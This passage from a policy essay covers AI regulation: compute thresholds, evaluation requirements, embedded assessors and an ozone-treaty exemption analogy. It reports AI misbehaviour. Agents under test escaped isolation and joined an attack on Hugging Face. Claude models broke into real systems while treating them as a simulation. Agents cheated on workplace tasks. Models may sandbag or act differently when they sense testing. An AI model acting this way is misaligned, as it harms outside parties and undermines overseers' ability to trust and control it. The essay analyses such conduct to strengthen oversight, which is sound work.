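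The EU has had some means of pressure since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff at the time (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Testing also measures what a model can do, which only roughly indicates how much computation went into it.

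Ozone officials had an easier job because someone had to make CFCs, ship them in drums and sell them. A finished training run leaves behind a file, an electricity bill and some logs that the developer controls.

Chips are the closest equivalent to drums of CFCs. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could track where large numbers of them go. This would give an upper limit on what each data centre could train, but the limit is often too high to be useful. At the speed in the earlier example, a training run on 100,000 chips could pass the EU's threshold in a little over two days, but for most of the year the same chips are used to answer customers' questions or run experiments. An inspector who knew only the number of chips could not tell whether the company had trained one large model, several small ones or none.

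A higher threshold is easier to check. The same 100,000 chips would have to run without interruption for more than three weeks to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. A run that long is harder to hide among other jobs, and fewer sites could do it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, took this approach by requiring cloud companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had very fast connections between machines. At half its top speed, a cluster with exactly that capacity would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days.

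An inspector would need records from inside the data centre to learn what the chips were doing. Chips could log their work, and the inspector could rerun a small sample of the training to check whether it gives the recorded result. However, the developer keeps the chips in its own building, and their makers don't claim to protect them against physical attack, so the developer might be able to tamper with a chip and falsify its log. A developer could also train part of a model in a country that admits no inspectors.

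A panel should judge separately whether training compute can be verified when a developer cooperates and when it hides a run. An auditor with access to a cooperative developer's logs, bills and engineers could probably already confirm a compute count to within the EU's 30 per cent margin. Nobody has shown that an outsider could find a training run that a developer or government was determined to conceal. Audits of cooperative developers may be enough for a domestic law that can punish false statements, but a treaty between rivals would need something closer to the ability to detect concealed runs.

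### Which models the line catches

The EU meant its compute threshold to cover the most advanced models, which "a handful of companies" were developing at the time, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Bertuzzi reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the coming months.

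This was predictable, because the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If the largest runs were level with the EU's threshold in late 2023, they would now be about 64 times above it. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so California's threshold, which is ten times the EU's, could be as crowded by the end of 2027 as the EU's was becoming in the spring of 2026. Raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, a proposal that the same paper cites, would delay the problem by about as long.

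At the same time, developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If better methods halved the amount needed every year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 could be as capable as one that took 4 × 10²⁵ in 2024, yet fall outside the EU's presumption. Distillation can reduce the computation faster, because a small model learns from a large one that is already trained.

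These two trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. A threshold meant to regulate whoever is at the frontier should rise as training runs grow, while one meant to catch every model that could help someone build a biological weapon should fall as methods improve. The AI Act leans towards the first aim, since it defines the abilities that matter as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. *California SB 53* (2025) was also written for the frontier, but it includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law. A panel cannot judge whether a threshold is set correctly until governments tell it which aim they have.

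#### Computation at the time of use

A model can also become more capable without further training. If it writes out long chains of reasoning, or tries a problem many times and picks the best answer, it can solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on this kind of computation.

Adding the compute used to run a model to its training total would not work. If the 200-billion-parameter model made a thousand attempts at one hard problem, writing 100,000 tokens each time, it would use 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is about 1/300,000 of the compute used in its original training, so the total would barely change, however dangerous the answer. But if the model served millions of customers and wrote a trillion tokens a day, a month of ordinary use would equal the original training. Every popular model would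 eventually cross the threshold, even if people used it mostly to write emails.

Governments would need a separate rule for how models are used, perhaps a limit on how much computation an unverified customer can apply to a single task. Alternatively, they could require developers to test a model with as much computation as a well-funded attacker could afford.

### Compute, capability or revenue

Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of these weaknesses. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines several ways to get around the thresholds but still supports their use, mainly because they are an easy, if imperfect, way to pick out potentially dangerous systems for more attention. *Beyond Training* considers them a useful first screen but no substitute for rules on what happens after training. The Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy but the most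 suitable criterion for now.

An alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. This is closest to what governments care about, and the AI Act already allows it, because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. But somebody has to test a model to learn its abilities, and by then it exists and could be stolen. It is also hard to choose the tests. In its guidelines, the Commission declines to list the abilities that make a model general-purpose because it considers a precise list infeasible. Early in 2026 the Commission set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk for that year but kept the review of the compute threshold as a priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

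Revenue is much easier to check, because companies already have accountants and auditors. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state's amendment now defines large developers by revenue instead of computing. This spares small companies the most expensive duties. But investors can pay for a huge training run before a company has sold anything. A start-up with $5 billion in the bank and no customers would owe only the lighter duties in New York, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

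Some duties make more sense for a whole company than for one model. A developer needs to protect its weights, methods and unreleased models together, and it may use its most dangerous model only internally. New York's law partly reflects this by requiring large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally and to send the state a summary, normally every three months. A company-wide rule also removes the incentive to split one model into several that each stay below the threshold. However, regulators still need a way to decide which companies to cover, and computation is again the obvious candidate.

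Using these tests in sequence is probably best. A compute threshold would identify developers before training, and a test of abilities would then determine which models need strong safeguards. Revenue should affect only how much paperwork a company has to do, not whether it has to secure a model that could cause a catastrophe.

### Moving the line

The Parties to the ozone treaty can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already lists without a new ratification. This kind of decision is called an *adjustment*. If the Parties cannot reach consensus, they can pass an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every Party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

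Adding a new chemical to the ozone treaty requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it. At one meeting in 1992, the Parties brought the end of CFC production forward to 1996 by adjustment, but had to put methyl bromide under control by amendment.

An AI treaty could adopt the ozone treaty's distinction between adjustments and amendments. Raising a threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would be an adjustment, because the Parties would already have accepted that training computation triggers duties. Adding a limit on the computation used to run a model would be an amendment, because it would regulate something new.

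| | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment | Assessment panels | The Parties together | Nobody |
| EU threshold | AI Office, after consulting scientists, industry and civil society | European Commission | Parliament or Council, by objecting within three months, or six if they extend the period |
| California threshold | Department of Technology, yearly from 1 January 2027 | State legislature | Governor, by veto |
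| New York threshold | A new state office, yearly from 1 January 2028 | State legislature | Governor, by veto |

The EU has the fastest procedure of the four on paper, but the Commission has been slow to use it. The law requires the Commission to change the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, and under one of the Act's recitals, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, it should do so over time. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. In April 2026 it had still not committed to a change. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review", and a year after Bertuzzi's report the number in the law was unchanged. The largest training runs would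 have grown about fourfold in that time.

The delay may be partly political. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, while experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. A higher threshold would free some developers from their duties, so whoever proposes it will seem to be doing those companies a favour. A panel could help by publishing how many models are above the threshold, who makes them, and which have dangerous abilities.

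California's legislators considered a faster procedure and rejected it. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of the developers it covers. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's sponsors removed this power to meet opponents' concerns and replaced it with a yearly report to the legislature. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out what the report must cover, including whether the definition of a frontier model still fits the most advanced models. A good argument for this arrangement is that elected representatives should decide who has to obey a law, and companies need to know the rules before they plan a training run. But the legislature can ignore the report, and even if it acts at once, the first new threshold could hardly apply before late 2027.

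The ozone timetable would be slow for AI too. Six months' notice of a proposal and six months before the decision takes effect add up to a year, not counting the time the panel needs. Ozone negotiators could accept this because they usually agreed on several steps at once, as they did for CFCs in 1990. The Parties then had to meet again only if they wanted to go faster.

Governments could write a similar schedule for a compute threshold, for example by letting it double every year unless they decide otherwise. But ozone limits only became stricter, whereas this schedule would exempt more models from the requirements at every step. Before each step, the panel could check whether any model between the old and new thresholds has a dangerous ability. If it finds one, the threshold should stay where it is until governments have voted.

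## Judging evaluation requirements

Before a threshold changes, somebody has to test the models that fall between the old threshold and the new one. Testing takes qualified people, computers, time and the developer's cooperation. A government can sensibly require testing only if enough of all four is available whenever a new model is ready.

The panel would also have to distinguish whether a test can be run from whether its results can support a decision. A test can be run if qualified people can access the model, try it on suitable tasks and report the results by a certain date. The results can support a decision if they would give a government good grounds for allowing or forbidding a release.

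A finished assessment doesn't always provide those grounds. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's staff saw confidential material, and in May they reported that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. This did not mean that the models were dangerous, so the review would not have settled whether a minister should approve or block them that week.

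### Which version to test, and when

A model changes throughout its training, so a rule has to specify which version the testers get. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of developers about safety, OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model, including the American and British government institutes, had received early versions as well as the final candidates for release. But METR had relatively little time with o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and expected that more effort would have drawn better performance out of the model. So although a hurried test can reveal a dangerous ability, the model may still have one when testers find nothing.

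Even a thorough test of the final version may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that companies often use a model internally long before they release it. The risk also depends on procedures that testers can't see if they receive only the finished model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it. Apollo wants to work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this argument. Still, the worst known incident of 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing its agents internally, and a law requiring tests before release would not have covered it.

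METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed each participating company instead of each model. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company was about to release anything. Regular assessments would be easier to staff than a test of every new model, because testers would know their workload in advance. But a company could finish a much more capable model the week after an assessment, so governments would probably want a shorter test then too.

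A rule must also specify whether to test the model alone or the whole agent, which includes the software that lets the model carry out tasks. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, says that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, but that assessing a complete agent is still expensive. The choice can greatly change a score. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, and 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure anything dangerous, but scores on a hacking test could vary in the same way. Testers who used only the standard setup might then greatly underestimate what a skilled criminal could do with the model.

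### People, time and money

METR's investigation of that OpenAI incident gives a rough idea of what intensive work requires. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 of free computing credits and took no payment. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them fuller records. They published their report four weeks after the first visit began.

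The computing probably cost much more than the people. Even if all three investigators worked full time for those four weeks, the credits would come to more than $6,600 for each of their 60 working days. This investigation took place after the event, but testers do similar work before a release. They run the model many times, read what it did and ask the developer to explain what they don't understand.

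Reviewing a developer's own evidence can also take weeks. METR (2026) published its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, meaning a model working against its developer, 29 days after the date of the version it read.

The time needed also grows with the number of dangers. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of deception, hacking, the planning of laboratory work, and long tasks that the model carries out alone. Someone who can tell whether a model's advice would work in a biology laboratory may know nothing about hacking, so a rule that covers four dangers may need four teams.

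For METR, the best-known evaluator, trained testers and access to models seem to be scarcer than money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough to employ 142 people for a year even at $500,000 each. But METR can't hire testers who haven't been trained, and its staff can't assess a model that a developer won't show them. A legal duty to give access would solve the second problem quickly, while training enough testers would take longer.

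### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two leading developers have therefore accepted that outsiders can study unreleased models without putting company secrets at unacceptable risk. A company that says this is impossible would have to explain how its situation differs from theirs.

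The arrangements vary a lot in what the outsiders may see and publish.

| Assessors | Staff and time | Access | Limit on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require redactions in set categories, and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records and approved employees | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees tell it |
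| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many records of past runs | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

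In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argues that employees help assessors find their blind spots. Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

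Even when an evaluator has deep access, the public may not be able to check its findings. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR for much of its reasoning. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable reason, since a safety report that speeds up the race would partly defeat its purpose.

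Governments could deal with this by requiring a complete confidential report and a redacted public one. Transluce will do something similar by giving its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the law requires such a report, the regulator should also get the complete version.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges doubts METR's independence, and argues that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The last point is the best argument for turning voluntary access into a legal duty like that of banks, which can't turn their examiners away. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

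### Comparing models from outside

Evaluators can run some useful tests without working inside an AI developer. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of results from 17 sets of tests, with reports on 78 models. Gray Swan runs its tests on each new release and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

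One set measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), it has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent needing to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it shows that a developer whose agents cheat in most runs can't blame the state of the technology.

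The same tracker shows why a ranking may not be enough for a decision. In its tests of attempts to get help with chemical weapons, attackers broke through the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4 per cent of attempts and of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7 per cent. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success within about 50 attempts on the OpenAI model and 12 on the Google one. The OpenAI model is better protected, but a government would still need to decide beforehand how much resistance is enough, because if it approved whichever model ranked first, it might approve one that a patient attacker could defeat in an afternoon.

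### When a result can't support a decision

A model may behave well because it has noticed that someone is testing it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. This is a serious problem for tests of what a model chooses to do, such as whether it will deceive its users. It matters less for tests of what a model can do, since a model that breaks into a practice network has shown that ability even if it recognised the test. But a model that fails might be deliberately underperforming.

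Testers can reduce this problem by comparing test results with records of the model's ordinary work. In a pilot, Apollo will check whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their safeguards during internal use, which looks less like a test. It will also examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Tests also become outdated quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1 per cent, and eight months later one reached 100 per cent. Once every leading model solves every task in a hacking test, testers know that all of them have the ability but can't tell which is more dangerous. A law that named a particular test could become useless before its first deadline. It would be better for the law to name the ability and let a technical body replace the tests, though developers would then be less certain what they had to pass.

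Evaluators can disagree about what the evidence means even when they have good access to it. METR said that much of the redacted material from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so more access might not have settled the matter.

A result can also arrive late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. An early warning that arrives 16 weeks later is of little use to a regulator, although METR published its newer October assessment on the same day.

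Starting from a precise claim can make a test more useful. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI defines a *safety claim* as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. The claim should name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't break into a company network within a week without human help. A government could announce in advance that a single successful break-in during the agreed tests would block the model's release, so testers would know what to look for.

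OpenAI also wants developers to have time to fix problems before assessors publish their report. This is reasonable, because a published weakness could help criminals. But after the fix, the report describes an earlier version of the model, so the timetable needs to include time for a second test.

### The 2026 test incidents

Some tests are themselves dangerous. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR found that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

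The UN's scientific panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to this breach. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control but warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It recommended checking the system around an AI model as well as the model itself.

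The panel published the brief ten weeks after the attack ended. The brief was unedited and the panel had METR's investigation to draw on, but the speed is still an encouraging sign that an international body could answer an urgent question within 90 days.

Developers other than OpenAI have also lost control of tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. British government testers reported a separate incident,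 and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

The Anthropic models treated real systems as part of a simulation. The opposite problem is a model that behaves well because it suspects a test. Developers can't solve both problems just by making tests more realistic, because a model that accidentally reaches a real network during a very realistic test has less reason to hold back if it thinks the network is part of the exercise.

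An evaluation requirement therefore needs safe test facilities as well as testers. Someone other than the builder should confirm that the facility has no route to outside systems, and check again after every change. A person should watch the tests and be able to stop them at once. The operator should also know whom to warn if something gets out. A sealed facility looks less like the real world, so the model may more easily recognise that it is being tested, but this drawback seems acceptable for hacking tests.

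Outside testers can also be a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic resumed outside cybersecurity testing after its own incidents, with new security requirements for evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. If a law had required such tests while they were suspended, Anthropic could have legally released a model only by testing it in an environment it no longer trusted. A panel asked about a deadline should count the facilities that are safe enough to use, as well as the testers.

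### How much delay a developer accepts

Anthropic's recent decisions give some idea of how one developer values lost time. Amodei announced the training delay of at least six weeks and wrote that, as an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

A two-week test of internal risks could take place during that wait without delaying Anthropic further. A six-week test would last as long as the longer delay, but Anthropic chose when that training delay began and continued smaller-scale research during it. A compulsory test just before a rival's launch could hurt Anthropic more. If the rule applied to every leading developer, though, none would fall behind the others. Anthropic's behaviour suggests that a rich developer can bear delays of several weeks, but doesn't show how long a delay it could bear.

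### A timetable for one model

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must have outsiders test whether it can break into a computer network without human help. Contracts, security checks and a sealed facility are ready. Six testers give the model 200 tasks and let it attempt each one ten times. The numbers of tasks and attempts are invented, but the team is the same size as METR's at Anthropic.

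| Weeks after access | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Install the model in the facility and check that it works normally |
| 2–3 | Run the 2,000 attempts |
| **4–8** | **Read 400 records of what the model did (the step that limits the rest)** |
| 9 | Repeat doubtful tests |
| 10 | Write the report and give the government a complete copy |
| 11–12 | Let the developer check for confidential material, settle disputes and publish |

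If 50 attempts run at once and each takes six hours, the full set takes ten days. Software then picks out the 400 most suspicious records for people to read. Two testers look after the facility and the other four read. Each record takes two hours, so each reader finishes 20 in a 40-hour week, and the four finish all 400 in five weeks.

Doubling the number of readers would save two and a half weeks, compared with five days for doubling the number of computers. The testers could also let the software pick only 100 records, which would cut the reading to just over a week, but they might then miss the one run in which the model hid what it was doing.

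The timetable suggests different answers for the test periods of two, six and twelve weeks in the mandate proposed earlier. A two-week test can be run, but it can support only a decision to block the model. By then the testers would have started running the model and might have seen it break into a network, which would be a good reason to stop the release. If it had not, they could say very little. After six weeks, they would have finished the attempts and read 240 of the 400 records, enough for a provisional opinion. The government would have the complete report after ten weeks and the public after twelve.

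The direct cost would be modest. Six people working for twelve weeks is 360 working days, which would cost $540,000 at an assumed $1,500 a day. Computing on the scale of METR's investigation would add about $400,000, bringing the total to about $940,000. If the model would have earned $100 million a month, waiting ten weeks for the government's decision would postpone about $230 million of sales.

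The delay could get much longer if the testers were busy. Fifteen such models a year would need 180 weeks of a team's time. Four teams, each working 45 weeks a year, could handle them if the models arrived at even intervals, but they don't. Gray Swan has reports on five models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. If each had needed this test, the fifth would have waited up to twelve weeks for a free team. A fifth team would remove the wait, but it would bring the number of testers to 30, almost as many people as the EU's whole evaluation unit had in August, to check for only one danger.

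## How the ozone treaty granted exemptions

A developer that is still waiting for testers when a deadline arrives would probably ask for an exemption. The Parties to the ozone treaty received similar requests because some users of each chemical had nothing ready to replace it. The Parties refused some requests and kept renewing others for about twenty years.

When deciding on exemptions for CFCs, halons and most other controlled substances, the Parties to the ozone treaty ask whether a use is *essential*. For methyl bromide, they ask whether it is *critical*, which turned out to be much easier to show.

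### The four conditions for an essential use

The Parties adopted the essential-use test in 1992. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, they should allow new production after a phase-out date only if a use meets four conditions:

- It is necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society", including its cultural and intellectual life.
- There is no available alternative that is technically and economically feasible and also acceptable for health and the environment.
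- Users have taken every economically feasible step to use less of the chemical and let less of it escape.
- Existing stocks, including recycled ones, can't supply enough of the chemical at the quality needed. Governments must also consider what developing countries need from those stocks.

Hairspray fails the first condition. Preserving old books and archives might meet it as a cultural use, but the Parties excluded this use from the laboratory exemption in 1995, partly because some of the excluded uses had alternatives. Under the third condition, inhaler manufacturers had to try to capture the CFCs that escaped during filling and testing. The fourth condition's reference to quality also mattered for inhalers, because patients would not want to inhale CFCs recovered from an old refrigerator.

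The first two conditions determine whether a use is essential, and the other two determine whether anyone may make more of the chemical for it, so a use can be essential without justifying new production. Nobody needs an exemption to keep using existing stock, because the treaty limits production and trade, not use.

### From application to decision

Only a government can request an exemption, by submitting a formal "nomination", so a company has to persuade its own government first. The table follows the calendar in the *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2009) by the technology panel (TEAP).

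| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| September–October | Companies apply to their government |
| November–December | The government decides what to nominate |
| By 31 January | The government sends its nominations to the Ozone Secretariat |
| By 30 April | An options committee has reviewed each nomination and the technology panel has reported on it |
| June–July | A working group of the Parties discusses the report |
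| September–November | The Parties decide |

A company that wanted to use CFCs in 2011 had to apply in the autumn of 2009, more than a year ahead.

The government names experts who can answer the committee's questions, and committee members sometimes visit the factory. The panel then either recommends the nomination or reports that it can't. It won't evaluate a nomination that doesn't specify a quantity. By 2009 it had recommended only a few kinds of use, and it had declined to recommend CFCs for servicing refrigerators or for certain medical sprays other than inhalers for lung disease.

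The nomination form also asks whether a regulation requires the applicant to use the chemical and, if so, what anyone is doing to change it. Engineers can't solve that problem by themselves. In 2003, for example, the Parties authorised the Secretariat and the panel to talk to the UN's aviation body about rules that required halon on new aircraft.

If the Parties agree to an exemption, it covers a stated quantity of a particular chemical for a stated period, and they can attach conditions. The company still has to find a supplier, since nobody is obliged to make the chemical. Except for laboratory uses, the panel reviews the quantity every year and checks every two years whether the use is still essential. When the Parties extended the inhaler and rocket exemptions in 1995, they required governments to destroy any surplus or transfer it to another exempted use.

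After consulting the panel, the Secretariat can approve up to 20 tonnes in an emergency, if possible by transferring part of an existing exemption. The Parties review the case at their next meeting. If an inhaler holds 20 grams of CFCs, 20 tonnes would fill a million inhalers, which could get a small country through a shortage.

### Halons

Halons were the first chemicals to go through this procedure because their phase-out date came first. In 1993 the Parties followed the experts' advice and approved none of the nominations, setting the amount of new halon needed for 1994 at zero in Decision V/14. They reasoned that feasible alternatives existed for "most applications" and that existing and recycled stocks contained enough good-quality halon. They approved nothing for 1995 either.

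Some users, such as airlines, had no good replacement for halon, and putting out a fire on an aircraft was clearly necessary for safety. A nomination for aircraft could therefore have met the first two conditions. It could still have failed the fourth, because airlines could buy halon from someone who no longer needed it.

The Parties did make an exception in 1996, when they authorised halon 2402 for fire protection in Russia. Russian equipment used this type of halon, so other countries' large stocks of halon 1301 were presumably of little help.

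TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) estimates that those stocks of halon 1301 will run out in 2035, give or take four years. That fits the panel's 1991 estimate of up to 45 years well, partly because some countries went on producing halon after 1994.

Civil aviation may then need an exemption, which the Parties never had to grant it in the 1990s. The panel has suggested that the Parties consider changing the exemption procedure first, because individual countries won't be able to work out how much halon their civil aviation needs each year. An airliner may belong to a company in one country and have its extinguishers refilled in another, so it isn't obvious which government should request the exemption for its halon. In July 2026, delegates discussed the continued use of halon in aircraft, according to the IISD, the research institute that publishes the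 Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

### Asthma inhalers

The Parties first exempted CFCs for inhalers in 1994, for use in 1996 and 1997. A year later they extended the exemption to 2001, subject to regular reviews. Since patients plainly needed their medicine, most of the later argument was about whether companies and governments were trying hard enough to replace the CFCs. The Parties kept adding requirements:

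| Year | New requirement |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Companies must show that they are researching alternatives and teaching doctors and patients about them |
| 2000 | In industrialised countries, a new CFC inhaler approved after that year must prove that it is essential |
| 2003 | Governments must specify the drug and the intended market for each request |
| 2004 | Governments should aim to keep no more than one year's supply in stock |
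| 2007 | Companies must commit to reformulating each product and give a timetable |

These rules dealt with a problem that better technology alone had not solved. According to TEAP's *2002 Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2003), CFC inhalers, CFC-free inhalers and dry-powder inhalers each had a third of the EU market in 2001. Yet inhalers worldwide still used about 7,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, weighted by harm to ozone. The panel warned that the availability of alternatives would not complete the switch away from CFCs without effective national plans, and only ten of the 43 industrialised countries had submitted one.

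Seven countries asked for inhaler exemptions for 2004 and 2005. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 November 2003* (2003), the EU and Switzerland asked the United States why it wanted more CFCs than it had used in 2002. The American delegates replied that they had allowed for the worst case because patients' lives depended on the drugs. This is a reasonable way to plan a medicine supply, but it also explains why exemptions tend to exceed actual use.

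The EU wanted to end the inhaler exemptions as soon as possible. An industry group whose members had invested in CFC-free inhalers supported the EU, since every exemption helped competitors that had been slower to change. The United States objected to a 2007 deadline, and Russia warned that the new inhalers were expensive. The Parties settled on a narrower rule. After their 2005 meeting, an industrialised country could get no CFCs for any inhaler unless it had submitted a plan to stop using them in inhalers whose only active ingredient was salbutamol, a common drug for relieving asthma attacks.

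In 2008 the Parties extended most of the same rules to developing countries, which could request exemptions once their own phase-out date arrived in 2010. China and Russia were among the last countries to receive CFCs for inhalers, in the mid-2010s, almost twenty years after the exemption began.

### Rockets and spacecraft

The Parties granted the United States an exemption from 1996 to 2001 for 1,1,1-trichloroethane, a solvent used in making rocket motors for the Space Shuttle and Titan rockets. Workers used it to clean parts and prepare surfaces for bonding. Russia later received exemptions for CFC-113, which its aerospace industry used as a cleaning solvent. Its allowance fell from 100 tonnes for 2012 to 75 tonnes for 2015, the last year of the exemptions.

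Society's need for a rocket is harder to argue than a patient's need for an inhaler, but a poor bond in a rocket motor could kill a crew, and engineers might not discover it until launch. The safety argument was therefore probably stronger for keeping the old solvent in existing designs than for using it in new ones.

### Laboratories

Laboratories use small amounts of these chemicals for many purposes, such as measuring pollution or calibrating instruments. If every country had to nominate each use, the paperwork could cost more than the chemicals. The Parties therefore gave laboratories a *global exemption*, which covers all of them without individual nominations. It initially applied to 1996 and 1997, and the Parties extended it several times before making it indefinite in 2019.

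They also removed uses from the list once those uses no longer needed the exemption. In 1995 they excluded laboratory refrigerators, the cleaning of electronics and the sterilising of materials. From 2002 they also excluded tests for oil in water, tests for tar in road materials and the detection of fingerprints. A country that still needed the chemical for one of these uses could submit an ordinary nomination, so it had recourse if the list was wrong.

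Some laboratories had little choice but to use a controlled substance, because official test standards required it. The Parties urged standards bodies to rewrite these methods. An open-ended exemption probably made that less urgent, but the amounts were small. In 2002 the panel estimated that laboratory and various other minor uses together came to about 1,500 weighted tonnes a year, roughly a fifth of the amount used in inhalers.

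### A different test for methyl bromide

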